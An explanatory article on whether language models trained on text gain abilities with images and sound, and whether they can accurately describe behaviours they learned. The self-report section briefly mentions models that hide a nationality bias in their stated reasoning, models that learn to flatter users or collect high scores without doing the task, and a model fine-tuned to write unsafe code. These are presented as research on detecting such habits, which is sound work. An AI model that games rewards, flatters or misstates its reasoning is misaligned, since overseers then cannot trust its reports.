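# Does training on text carry over to images and sound, and do language models know what they have learned?

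## The two questions and the terms they need

A large language model is a computer system that produces text one small piece at a time, and it is the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build such a model mainly by making it predict, billions of times, how a piece of existing writing continues. Today's assistants also accept photographs and recordings, and they answer questions about themselves, such as whether they can read a chart or how they arrived at a sum.

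Does training on text give a model any ability with images, sound and other kinds of data? And do a model's statements about its abilities match what it can do? Both questions are about whether a model can use what it learned in one format in another, such as by applying a skill learned from text to images, or describing a habit it learned from examples. Researchers call each kind of data, such as text, images, video or sound, a *modality*.

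### Learning by predicting text

In the technical sense that Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, a language model takes the words so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "so long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. If it picks "all", the probability of "the" as the next word rises to 0.77, so the two-word continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication gives the probability of a text of any length:

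$$\Pr(w_1w_2w_3\cdots w_n)=\Pr(w_1)\times\Pr(w_2\mid w_1)\times\Pr(w_3\mid w_1w_2)\times\cdots\times\Pr(w_n\mid w_1\cdots w_{n-1})$$

Each $w$ here is a *token*, a word or part of a word, and the upright bar means "given". Most common English words are single tokens, while a twelve-word German title in the textbook takes 27 tokens. The model turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. A network of simple computing units then transforms these lists layer by layer to produce a prediction. The adjustable numbers in the network are its *weights*. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them.

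*Pretraining* sets the model's weights through *next-token prediction*. The model guesses each next token in a text, over trillions of tokens, and after each guess the program shifts the weights slightly so that the right token becomes likelier. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1951, in which a player guesses a passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after every miss. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, which is 0.82 if that probability was 0.44 and 2.53 if it was 0.08. This training teaches more than grammar. A model that has to complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" does better if it has learned that all three are flowers. It can also learn that "difficult" means much the same as "hard", because the two words appear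 in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin note that vision and contact with the real world can make a model more powerful, but that text alone is already remarkably useful.

A pretrained model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about gravity. Developers correct this with *supervised fine-tuning*. They collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but only the tokens of the response count towards the error. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a rule scores them (for example, by checking the result of a maths problem or estimating which answer people would prefer), and training makes the high-scoring answers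 more likely.

Neither method requires anyone to describe the desired behaviour. A model can learn to be brief from a thousand short examples, or from higher scores for short answers, without ever being instructed to "be brief". Whether it could tell a user that it tends to be brief is a separate question.

### Getting an image into a language model

A text-trained model accepts a sequence of embeddings, not pixels, so an image has to be converted into such a sequence. An *encoder* does the first part of this conversion. It is a network that turns an image or a sound into lists of numbers another network can use. Vo (2026), in the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes a popular design that cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each with 768 colour values. The encoder converts each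 patch into a list of numbers that reflects both the patch and its surroundings.

Those lists follow the encoder's own scheme, which the language model has never met. A *projector*, a small trained layer, converts them into inputs that the language model accepts; the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls it a bridge. A *vision-language model* is any model that takes images and text and answers in text, and many consist of just these parts. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the arrangement as

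$$V=E(x),\qquad Z=P(V),\qquad p(a\mid x,q)=f(a\mid [Z;\mathrm{emb}(q)])$$

The encoder $E$ turns the image $x$ into patch lists $V$, and the projector $P$ turns those into $Z$. The language model $f$ then takes $Z$ followed by the embedded question $q$ as input, processes the patches just as it would words, and predicts the answer $a$. In the experiments, training changes only the projector's weights, while those of the encoder and the language model stay fixed, or *frozen*. The projector has about 50 million weights and the largest language model has 743 billion, so with that model the trained part is less than 0.01% of the total.

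Someone with enough general knowledge could guess the answers to many questions about pictures without seeing the pictures. Lee and colleagues therefore ask the same model every question twice, once with the image and once without it. They call the version without the image the *blind* control, and the difference between the two scores measures how much the image contributed.

Their projector learns from images that come with questions and answers. This is *paired data*, in which each example joins two modalities, such as a photograph and its caption. In *unpaired data*, each modality is separate, as with a library of books and a folder of unlabelled films.

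Vo treats images, text and sound as different projections of one underlying state of the world, which gives some reason to hope that unpaired data might be enough. A thunderstorm leaves traces in films, sound recordings and newspaper reports, so a model that has learned a good deal about storms from the reports may already have some of what it needs to understand the films. But a common cause is not enough by itself for the model to match words to flashes of light. It could learn to predict both text and video well without connecting the two.

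### An argument about videos and self-knowledge

That possibility came up in a 2025 exchange on the forum LessWrong, under a post called *Do models say what they learn*. The post describes using reinforcement learning to teach a small chat model to approve loans for Canadian applicants and reject American ones, then checking whether the reasoning the model wrote before each decision gave nationality as a reason.

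A commenter argued that models usually don't know what they learn. According to the commenter, a model trained on text and on videos can't talk sensibly about the videos at all until it also trains on data that connects the two. Otherwise, the commenter reasoned, Gemini, Google's family of multimodal models, would have been a step change, and people could gain insight into all kinds of data just by training a language model on it. For example, they could train one on years of seismograph readings and ask what the readings contain. The commenter concluded that models have no "conscious access" to the skills they use to make predictions, and that nobody should be surprised when they don't describe those skills.

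A researcher replied that models can report some of what they have learned, and cited a paper by the researcher's own group on models that describe behaviours acquired in fine-tuning. The commenter conceded having overstated the case for simple scenarios, but thought a simple mechanism might explain them. A model fine-tuned to write unsafe code may already have had an internal signal for "unsafe code" and words to describe it, and fine-tuning may only have left that signal permanently on. The commenter doubted that an equally simple signal existed for favouring Canadians, though more powerful models might report even that correctly. Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer, and the commenter attributed failures in harder cases to a fundamental limitation of transformers as developers now train them.

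The weak point is the step from videos to self-knowledge, because talking about a video means describing the world, while reporting a learned behaviour means describing the model. In the loan study, the behaviour and the report are both text, so the model doesn't have to connect different modalities. A model could fail on unpaired videos and still state its lending rule correctly, or caption photographs well and misdescribe its own habits, so the two claims need separate evidence. A developer can test the claim about videos directly by training on text and images with paired examples and again without them. The claim about self-knowledge depends heavily on the kind of report requested.

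### What "transfer" can mean

An invented skill helps separate the possibilities. Given a grid with a few shapes and one marked cell, the task is to name the shape nearest the mark, counting steps along rows and columns. A text puzzle might put a circle at column 2, row 3, a square at column 7, row 3, and a triangle at column 5, row 8, with the mark at column 4, row 4. The circle is three steps away, the square four and the triangle five, so the answer is the circle. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of these puzzles, all in words, until it reliably solves new ones. Does the skill transfer to pictures of grids?

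*Zero-shot transfer* would mean that the model solves the drawn puzzles at once, with no further training. The test needs a model that can already take in images but has met this puzzle only in text. The tester compares its score on drawn grids with the score of the same model before the text puzzles. Without that comparison, a good result might show only that the model could find nearby shapes in pictures all along. With three shapes to choose from, guessing gives one right answer in three. (In Jurafsky and Martin, "zero-shot" describes a prompt without worked examples. In work on transfer the condition is stricter: no training on the skill in that format either.)

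If the model accepts only text, the developer can freeze it and attach an encoder and a projector. This is *transfer through a small trained connector*. A fair test trains the projector on ordinary captioned photographs and excludes grids, because a projector trained on drawn puzzles might learn part of the solution itself. If the combined system solves drawn grids, and an otherwise identical system whose language model was not trained on the text puzzles does not, the skill came from text and the connector only gave the model access to the picture. This result would not refute the commenter's claim about videos, because the projector learned from paired data. The encoder may have as well, since CLIP, one of the most popular encoders, learned from images matched with captions.

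A *learning advantage* is a weaker form of transfer, in which training on text reduces the number of drawn examples a model needs. To test for it, the developer trains two models on drawn puzzles, one already trained on the text puzzles and the other on the same amount of unrelated text, and counts how many drawn examples each needs to reach, say, 90 per cent accuracy. Both may start at one in three. If the first needs 2,000 examples and the second needs 10,000, the text puzzles helped, although a zero-shot test would have found no benefit. A report that a skill "did not transfer" can therefore be true of zero-shot transfer even when there is a learning advantage.

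### What a model can report about itself

The same grid serves for self-reports, which here means any statement a model makes about its own abilities, behaviour or inner workings.

A model might report *what behaviour it learned*. To test this, the developer changes the training examples so that the prompt only tells the model to pick a shape, and the approved answer is always the nearest one, though the word "nearest" never appears. In a fresh conversation, with no examples in view, the tester asks which shape the model tends to pick. To guard against lucky guesses, the developer also trains a second model to pick the farthest shape, and each model should describe its own behaviour correctly. The commenter's deflating explanation applies here too, because "nearest" is an ordinary idea that any language model already has a word for. A stranger rule, such as picking the nearest shape in odd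 rows and the farthest in even ones, would be a harder test. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives a practical reason to want such reports. Fine-tuning can teach a model things nobody intended, such as flattering the user or collecting high scores without doing the task properly, and developers would find these more easily if they could ask the model.

A separate question is whether a model can report *how it does a task*. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes tests in which researchers ask a model to explain why it chose a move or what the rules of a game are. On the grid, a model might explain that it counts steps along rows and columns. A language model can easily produce a plausible explanation, so the tester needs a puzzle on which the stated method and a rival give different answers. For example, the mark could be at column 1, row 1, with a square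 at column 4, row 1, and a circle at column 3, row 3. The square is nearer by steps, three against four, but the circle is nearer in a straight line, about 2.8 cells against 3. A model that claims to count steps and keeps choosing the circle in such puzzles has misdescribed its method, even if it solves most ordinary puzzles. The loan study also tests this kind of report, since its researchers compared the reasons the model wrote down with the fact that decided the outcome.

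The third thing to ask for is *how likely success is*. Before each puzzle, the model states the probability that it will answer correctly, called a *success prediction*, and the tester compares these predictions with the results. *Overconfidence* is the average prediction minus the success rate. If the model gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for four puzzles and solves the first and third, its average prediction is 0.75 and its success rate is 0.5, so its overconfidence is 0.25. A second measure, *AUROC*, is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a puzzle it solved than to one it failed. Guessing would give 0.5. In this example, there are four ways to pair a solved puzzle with a failed one, and the solved puzzle has the higher prediction in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Subtracting 0.25 from every prediction would remove the overconfidence without changing the AUROC. A model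 can therefore be very overconfident overall and still predict fairly well which tasks are harder for it.

A tester can also ask for the model's prediction before showing it a grid in a new format. A model that has practised only on written puzzles would then have to judge whether its skill carries over to a drawing, and the tester could check that judgment by giving it the drawing to solve.

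## What a model trained only on text knows about sight and sound

A language model with no encoder attached can't receive a picture or a recording. It can still describe a frog, compare two colours from their numerical codes, and write a program that draws a bicycle. Researchers have used tasks like these to measure how much a model can learn about sight and sound from text.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that text alone leaves out the essential part. They distinguish *form*, such as marks on a page, from *meaning*, which they define as a relation between form and something outside language:

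$$M \subseteq E\times I$$

$E$ is the set of expressions, and $I$ is the set of things that speakers intend to communicate. $M$ contains every pair $(e,i)$ in which a speaker can use $e$ to convey $i$, and understanding means getting from $e$ to $i$. A text-only model trains on a long list of expressions without what speakers intended to communicate by them. Bender and Koller argue that no such list, however long, is enough to work out the pairs.

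Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict what one islander will reply to the other. It could probably keep up small talk. But it has never seen a coconut, so it couldn't pick one out from a row of objects, and it couldn't help an islander make a weapon out of sticks to fight off a bear. Another of their thought experiments is close to the LessWrong commenter's claim about videos. They think a model trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, could not say how many dogs are jumping in a new photograph.

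They accept that models learn which words resemble each other, but consider this a weak reflection of meaning. Much of the later evidence is relevant to how weak that reflection is.

### Colours and directions from words

Suppose that, in some collection of text, three colour words share sentences with three other words this often (the counts are invented):

| | sunset | flame | sea |
|---|---|---|---|
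| red | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| orange | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| blue | 2 | 2 | 9 |

A standard way to compare two rows is the cosine, which is 1 when the rows have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. For red and orange it is 145/146, or 0.99. For red and blue it is 43/(√146 × √89), or 0.38, and it is the same for orange and blue. So word counts alone can show that red is closer to orange than to blue.

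Suppose someone who can see, but who knows these words only from the table, is given three paint samples. This person could match "blue" to the odd one out, but would have to guess which of the others is "red", because swapping red and orange leaves every similarity unchanged. A larger and less regular set of colours would allow fewer such swaps, so the similarities might be enough to match most of the words to samples. Even then, somebody would have to look at the samples to see how similar they are to each other.

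In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues tested whether real models contain this kind of structure. They used colour data from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. The researchers placed the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour scale on which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. For 18 common colour words, they took embeddings from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models that learned by filling in missing words or spotting replaced ones. They averaged each word's embedding over the same set of plain sentences, such as "the skirt is red", to keep the contexts equal.

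They then computed the similarity of every pair of words and of every pair of colours. For two colours at distance $d$, they used $\exp(-0.001\,d^2)$, which gives 0.90 at a distance of 10 and 0.08 at 50, so colours beyond a certain distance count as different. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.24 for BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA. A value of 0.24 means the two rankings agree on about 62 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for unrelated rankings. The match is weak, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Simple word counts reached 0.11 to 0.17.

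The match looked much stronger when Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts a colour's coordinates from the word embeddings. With the score for shuffled colours subtracted, the formula explained up to 76 per cent of the variation with BERT and 78 per cent with ELECTRA. Using counts of nearby words instead of embeddings gave 70 to 72 per cent, so most of this information is already in which words appear near colour words. Fitting the formula also required real colour coordinates, which the embeddings alone did not supply.

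Text also holds information about where places are. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) reports that models of word association can recover large-scale geographical maps, and that text accounts for particular distortions in how adults perform on spatial tasks.

If a model has learned how words for directions or colours relate to one another, a few matched examples should be enough for it to work out the rest. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested this with GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI models from 2019 and 2020. They wrote small worlds as grids of zeros with a single 1. In a three-by-three grid, for example, the correct answer for a 1 in the top right corner is "northeast". The prompt gave examples of some directions, such as north and east, then asked about others, such as south and west. The colour version paired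 numerical colour codes with their names, with reds among the examples and blues in the test.

A model might have memorised such grids and codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. If someone points a lost walker east and calls it north, the walker will take west to be south, because the relations between the directions still hold. A model that relies on those relations should do equally well in a rotated world, and badly in one where the researchers have assigned the names at random. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did just that on the concepts missing from its examples:

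| | Original | Rotated | Random names | Guessing among the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

Allowing three attempts raised GPT-3's scores in the original worlds to 64, 60 and 34 per cent. The GPT-2 models, with at most 1.5 billion weights, did no better than chance on their first attempts at directions.

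These results answer part of Bender and Koller's argument. The similarities and relations a model learns from text can be accurate enough that, given a few matched examples, the model can interpret words that have none. The results do not refute the central claim, because the researchers had to supply those examples, and Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn meaning from data that goes beyond form. The grids were also made of text, with a location shown by the position of a 1 in a list of digits, which can be found without sight.

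### Comparing sounds, tastes and colours

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of stimuli written as text, such as two sound frequencies or two hex colour codes. The models rated how similar each pair would seem, and the researchers correlated the average of ten ratings with human judgments. The best model's correlation was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.84 for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute. The correlation between two halves of the human raters was 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants, so the models came close to the highest correlation that could be expected for those two.

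Two notes generally seem less alike the further apart they are, but Western listeners hear notes an octave apart as especially similar. The models' similarity ratings also jumped at the octave. GPT-4's correlation rose from 0.92 to 0.95 when the researchers shifted the frequencies slightly off standard notes, so it wasn't simply looking up those notes in a remembered table.

GPT-4's training included images, so its results alone can't show what a model learns from text. But all three models scored above 0.6 on pitch, loudness and colour, and GPT-3.5 had the best results for loudness and taste. GPT-4's lead over the others was about as large for pitch as for colour, which suggests that the lead came from better training on text. Showing GPT-4 the actual colours gave a correlation of 0.77, no better than the 0.79 it reached from colour names alone.

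GPT-4 did less well at naming colours. Given 330 colours and a list of 15 names, it chose "turquoise" as the main name for 46 of them, while people did so for 15. Its naming got worse when Marjieh and colleagues replaced hex codes with CIELAB coordinates, which suggests that it relied on a notation that is common in text. A person can have real knowledge about sound without hearing it. Someone deaf from birth could learn from a book that notes an octave apart sound alike, and could then rate pairs of frequencies much as these models did.

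### Where the written record is thin

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate the ratings that people had already given to about 4,400 English words on 18 scales. Seven scales are general, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is. Six measure how much people experience the thing through a given sense, and five measure how much they experience it through actions of a given part of the body. People write a lot about colours and musical notes, but much less about some of what the models had to estimate, such as how far the torso is involved in experiencing a flower.

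For each scale, Xu and colleagues compared how well a model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed with each other. GPT-3.5, which trained only on text, showed no detectable shortfall on four of the seven general scales, but it and Google's text-only PaLM fell short on every scale for the senses and the body. GPT-4 showed no detectable shortfall on any of the general scales, but fell short on two of the six senses and three of the five body parts. Hollander's *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models* used one of the same sets of human ratings and also found that models struggled.

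Xu and colleagues suspect that images explain part of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. GPT-4 improved most on the scales that correlate with vision in human ratings, and the strength of that correlation accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between scales. The figure was 26 per cent for Gemini and PaLM. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of which OpenAI has not disclosed. Xu and colleagues also report that the text-only model DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, so a stronger model may learn more from the same kind of data.

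The poor scores on smell, touch and movement need not conflict with the good ones on pitch and colour. Marjieh and colleagues asked for comparisons within one sense, often on scales that textbooks describe in detail, whereas Xu and colleagues asked how much each sense matters to thousands of ordinary words, something people seldom state. The gap concerns facts about human experience, so it matters even if a text-only model is only used to answer questions in words.

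### Drawing without seeing

A program that draws a bicycle must specify the position and size of the wheels, which a verbal description can leave vague. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked two versions of GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text to write such programs for shapes, objects and whole scenes. They ran the code and used CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, to rank the correct caption among the alternatives. The models could draw a row of bicycles and a birthday cake in the shape of a car. The drawings got worse from shapes to objects to scenes and lacked texture. The models often failed on precise arrangements of shapes, and all of them had difficulty with digits.

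Some of what the models had learned about appearance didn't show in a first attempt. The researchers repeatedly gave GPT-3.5 its own drawing code, but never the resulting pictures, and asked it to do better. After 20 rounds, its drawings came close to GPT-4's in quality. The revised drawings also beat the best of many separate attempts, so the gain didn't come just from having more tries.

Sharma and colleagues next used the drawings to train a separate vision network. They blended about 80,000 of them into 1.3 million training images, and the network learned from these without labels. They then froze the network and trained one final layer on labelled photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. It classified 36.2 per cent of photographs correctly, compared with 4.4 per cent for a network with random weights and 55.6 per cent for one that had learned from real photographs of places.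 GPT-4's training may have included images, but leaving out its drawings lowered the score only to 33.6 per cent.

So a text model's drawings contain visual structure that carries over to real photographs, but they add little to images from human-written programs. Training a vision network on a large collection of those images gave 44.8 per cent, and adding the models' drawings raised this to 46.0 per cent. In all these cases, the vision network processed the images and learned the names of objects from labelled photographs.

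Recognition was much harder for the language models. People had two minutes to sketch an object or a scene, and software recorded each sketch as drawing code. The models read the code and chose among five descriptions, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. On objects, GPT-4 scored 23 per cent and the two GPT-3.5 models scored 23 and 14 per cent. With only 162 sketches, 23 per cent could easily be luck. On scenes, the newer GPT-3.5 model scored 38 per cent, but GPT-4 scored only 21. Models often failed to recognise things that they could draw well themselves, especially when the sketch was unusual. They may have learned a standard way to draw a frog, for example, without being able to recognise one that someone else has drawn differently.

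Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, looked for signs of this kind of recognition inside newer models. They studied *features*, patterns of activity in a model that correspond to a particular concept. In Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, they found a feature that becomes active at sentences about eyes in several languages, at @ signs used as eyes in a face made of keyboard characters, and at circles used as eyes in SVG, a common format for drawing images with code. The feature depends on context, so an @ on its own does not activate it, and a small circle does so only after the code has drawn the outline of a face.

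Features like this also influence what a model draws. When Tarng and colleagues suppressed a "smile" feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model drew a frowning face, and a weaker adjustment produced a straight mouth. The order of the code also matters. The "nose" feature stayed inactive on a person's drawing of a dog until the researchers moved the line of code for the nose below the lines for the eyes. People draw the parts of a sketch in different orders, which may be one reason the older models did so badly on human sketches. The researchers describe these results as preliminary, and since Sonnet 4.5 also accepts photographs, the results may not be due to text alone. The same problem applies to most of today's leading models, which draw and code far better than GPT-3.5 but are no longer a clean test of what a model can learn from text alone.

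*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) tested Qwen3, a family of text-only models from Alibaba. The models were given captions to continue, with or without an instruction to imagine seeing the scene. For the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the continuation without the instruction discussed where the dish is popular, while the one with it mentioned fried rice, omelette and sauce. The instruction also made the model's internal grouping of captions more similar to an image encoder's grouping of the pictures. Adding random visual words to the captions made the groupings less similar, so the details had to suit the scene.

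The instruction also helped a little with questions about images. A separate vision-language model wrote a caption for each image, and Qwen3 answered yes-or-no questions from the caption alone. Asking Qwen3 to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent over 2,334 questions. The instruction did not improve calculation or translation. Knowledge of how things usually look can help a model fill in what a caption leaves out, but here the visual information came from the captioning model. Qwen3 could answer Bender and Koller's question about the jumping dogs if a caption mentioned two of them in mid-air. Without a caption, it would have no way to find the dogs in the photograph, however much text about dogs it had trained on.

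## Attaching a text-trained model to images, sound and other data

A text-trained model can describe the dogs in a photograph once an encoder and a projector have turned the photograph into inputs it can process. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) introduces a very simple version of this setup, called LiMBeR. Because LiMBeR changes so little, it helps show how much of the result comes from the language model and how much from the encoder.

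### From photograph to caption

Suppose the photograph shows a squirrel. The encoder, a version of CLIP, produces a 12 × 12 grid of lists, 144 in all, each with 3,072 numbers. The language model, GPT-J, has 6 billion weights and accepts lists of 4,096 numbers, so the encoder's lists are not even the right length. The projector converts each one with the same linear formula:

$$z_i=Wv_i+b,\qquad v_i\in\mathbb{R}^{3072},\quad z_i\in\mathbb{R}^{4096},\quad W\in\mathbb{R}^{4096\times 3072}$$

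Here $v_i$ is the encoder's list for position $i$ in the grid. Each number in $z_i$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $v_i$, plus a constant. GPT-J receives the 144 converted lists, followed by the words "A picture of", and continues the text, ideally with "a squirrel". The converted lists take the place of word embeddings but need not match the embedding of any word.

Training changes only $W$ and $b$, which together contain about 12.6 million numbers, 0.2 per cent as many as GPT-J. The training data are photographs with captions. For each photograph, the program measures the probability GPT-J gave to the caption's words, then works backwards through the model to find which changes to $W$ and $b$ would have raised it. GPT-J stays the same, so anything it has learned about squirrels comes from text.

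A linear formula can rotate, stretch and mix the encoder's lists, but it must apply the same rule to squirrels and buses. If the encoder doesn't distinguish squirrels from rabbits, no choice of $W$ will. The language model's concepts must also be arranged so that a single $W$ works for thousands of different objects. A good caption is therefore evidence about both the encoder and the language model. A later section discusses why two separately trained networks might arrange concepts so similarly.

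### What each encoder contributed

Merullo and colleagues paired GPT-J with four image encoders in turn. CLIP was trained on images with captions. NF-ResNet-50 was trained to sort images into named categories, which gave it some indirect exposure to language. BEiT was trained only to fill in hidden parts of images. The fourth encoder, used as a control, was an NF-ResNet-50 with random weights.

| Encoder | Caption score | Animals named correctly | Questions answered correctly |
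|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEiT | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| Random weights | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| No image | – | – | 37.0% |

The caption score, CIDEr, is higher when the wording matches human captions, especially in distinctive words, and can exceed 100. The animal test used photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and the questions came with four worked examples.

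With BEiT, GPT-J usually named the wrong animal, but often a similar one. Its most common wrong answer for each animal shared, on average, 62 per cent of a list of properties, such as claws and stripes, with the real animal. For mistakes with NF-ResNet-50 and CLIP, the figures were 68 and 59 per cent. BEiT thus conveyed roughly what an animal looked like, but usually not which animal it was.

BEiT might have contained the exact category in a form that a linear formula couldn't pass on. Merullo and colleagues checked this by training simple classifiers directly on the encoders' outputs. BEiT generally captured fine distinctions less well than the other two. Training BEiT further on labelled images raised its caption score from 22.3 to 51.0, with the same GPT-J and the same kind of projector. Much of the difference between encoders therefore came from whether they had learned the categories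 that people have words for.

BEiT also gives the clearest evidence about GPT-J, because BEiT had not been trained on any text, nor GPT-J on any images, before the projector was trained. Accuracy was only 13 per cent, but it was close to zero when the encoder had random weights. GPT-J must have had some organised knowledge of animals that the projector could use.

Captions can make this knowledge look greater than it is. If GPT-J correctly writes "the beach", it may add a sandcastle because sandcastles are common in writing about beaches. Answering questions about images is a stricter test, and the images helped much less there. With four worked examples, images encoded by CLIP raised accuracy by only 3.4 points over no image, and images encoded by BEiT lowered it by 5.3 points. Without worked examples, CLIP helped more, with accuracy of 33.3 per cent against 20.6 per cent for no image.

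Merullo and colleagues also trained a version in which they updated the encoder and small parts added to the language model. It scored 47.5 on captions and 41.5 per cent on questions, so the extra training gave no consistent benefit. The frozen approach was still in use in 2026, when Lee and colleagues applied it to a far larger language model.

### Learning a task from text and doing it with images

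Gu, Clark and Kembhavi (2022), in *I can't believe there's no images!*, removed images even from the training for the task itself. Their method, CLOSE, uses CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP's training places an image and its caption near each other in a shared space, so a model that learns to use the text vectors might also be able to use the image vectors.

During training, CLIP's text encoder turns a caption such as "two dogs jump over a log" into a single vector. A linear layer converts the vector into four inputs for T5, a language model, which also receives a question such as "How many dogs are there?" T5 and the linear layer learn to produce the answer, while CLIP stays frozen. At test time, the vector comes from a photograph instead.

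The two kinds of vector differ more than one might expect. The average cosine between a photograph and its own caption is 0.26, while that between two unrelated captions is 0.35. CLIP's training only requires a caption to be closer to its own image than to other images, so captions and images can still form separate clusters. Gu and colleagues compensate by adding random noise to each caption vector $t$ during training and rescaling the result to length 1:

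$$\tilde t=\frac{t+w\varepsilon}{\lVert t+w\varepsilon\rVert},\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\quad w=0.08$$

T5 then has to learn the task from inexact vectors, which prepares it for the change to images. The effect on captioning was large:

| | Text only, no noise | Text only, with noise | Trained with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (score) | 68.7 | 95.3 | 113.2 |
| Does the image support a statement? | 68.2% | 75.9% | 77.7% |
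| Questions about images | 59.8% | 62.9% | 67.9% |

The last row covers only questions whose answers appear in the matching captions. When the captions came from GPT-J instead of people, the best caption score was 78.9, compared with 98.4 for human captions in the same test. Gu and colleagues attributed many of the errors to style.

This comes close to zero-shot transfer as the first section defined it. T5 learned entirely from text to answer questions about scenes, and then did so with photographs, with a fairly small loss of accuracy. But CLIP had already learned to connect images and text from a large set of captioned images. CLOSE removes the need for paired examples of each new task, which can save a lot of work, but it still depends on the paired data used to train CLIP.

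### Reusing the network without its words

In these systems the language model still answers in words. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues asked in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) whether the network is useful even without its vocabulary. Predicting text requires a model to combine distant parts of a sequence, and the same ability might work on sequences of pixels or amino acids.

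The researchers gave GPT-2 a new input layer for raw data, such as image patches of 4 × 4 pixels, and a new output layer that picks one of a fixed set of categories. They froze the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and the feedforward layers, which process each token separately. They trained only the input and output layers, the embeddings that mark each token's position, and the parameters that rescale signals between layers. For the smallest GPT-2 on one image task, these made up 0.086 per cent of the weights.

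Two of the seven tasks involved strings of bits, and GPT-2 solved both perfectly. On nested arithmetic such as "the maximum of 4, 3 and the minimum of 2 and 3", it scored 38.4 per cent, against 38 for a transformer trained entirely on the task. It scored 68.2 per cent on sorting small photographs into ten categories, where the fully trained transformer scored 70.3, and 12.7 per cent on sorting proteins into 1,195 types of fold, where the transformer scored 9. The other two tasks used handwritten digits and a harder version of the photographs, shown in grey and one pixel at a time. Lu and colleagues concluded that language training had produced computation that works across modalities.

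A frozen network with random weights also did surprisingly well, scoring 34.3 per cent on arithmetic and 61.7 per cent on photographs, so a good part of the performance came from the transformer design and the few trained weights. Only GPT-2's advantage over the random network could be attributed to training on text.

The comparison with full training did not hold up, because it depends on the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for nearly every task. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and used separate validation data to choose the best rate for each setting. They also fixed the arithmetic task, where the original code had cut off long expressions and dropped the closing brackets.

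| Accuracy at the best learning rate | Arithmetic | Digits | Photographs | Photographs by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, trained on text | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trained, random start | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trained, text start | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Full training on the pixel task collapses at learning rates just above 0.001, so using that rate had made freezing look better than it was. With suitable rates, full training beat freezing on every task. Text training still helped the frozen network on every task, by 10.5 points on the pixel task. With full training, starting from text-trained weights added 5.8 points on the pixel task and slightly improved results on digits, but gave no gain on the other two. The frozen GPT-2 is therefore a poor substitute for a network trained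 on images, though starting from text-trained weights helps on some tasks.

Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, tried to make better use of that starting point. They begin with GPT-2's weights and a new input layer for images, then add a stage called *bridge training*, in which every image has a random label. The labels contain no information about the images, so the only regularities the network can learn are in the images themselves. Luo and Shen argue mathematically that, in a simplified network, the first layer's weights come to line up with the directions in which the images vary most. After bridge training, a simple classifier learns the real labels from the network's outputs.

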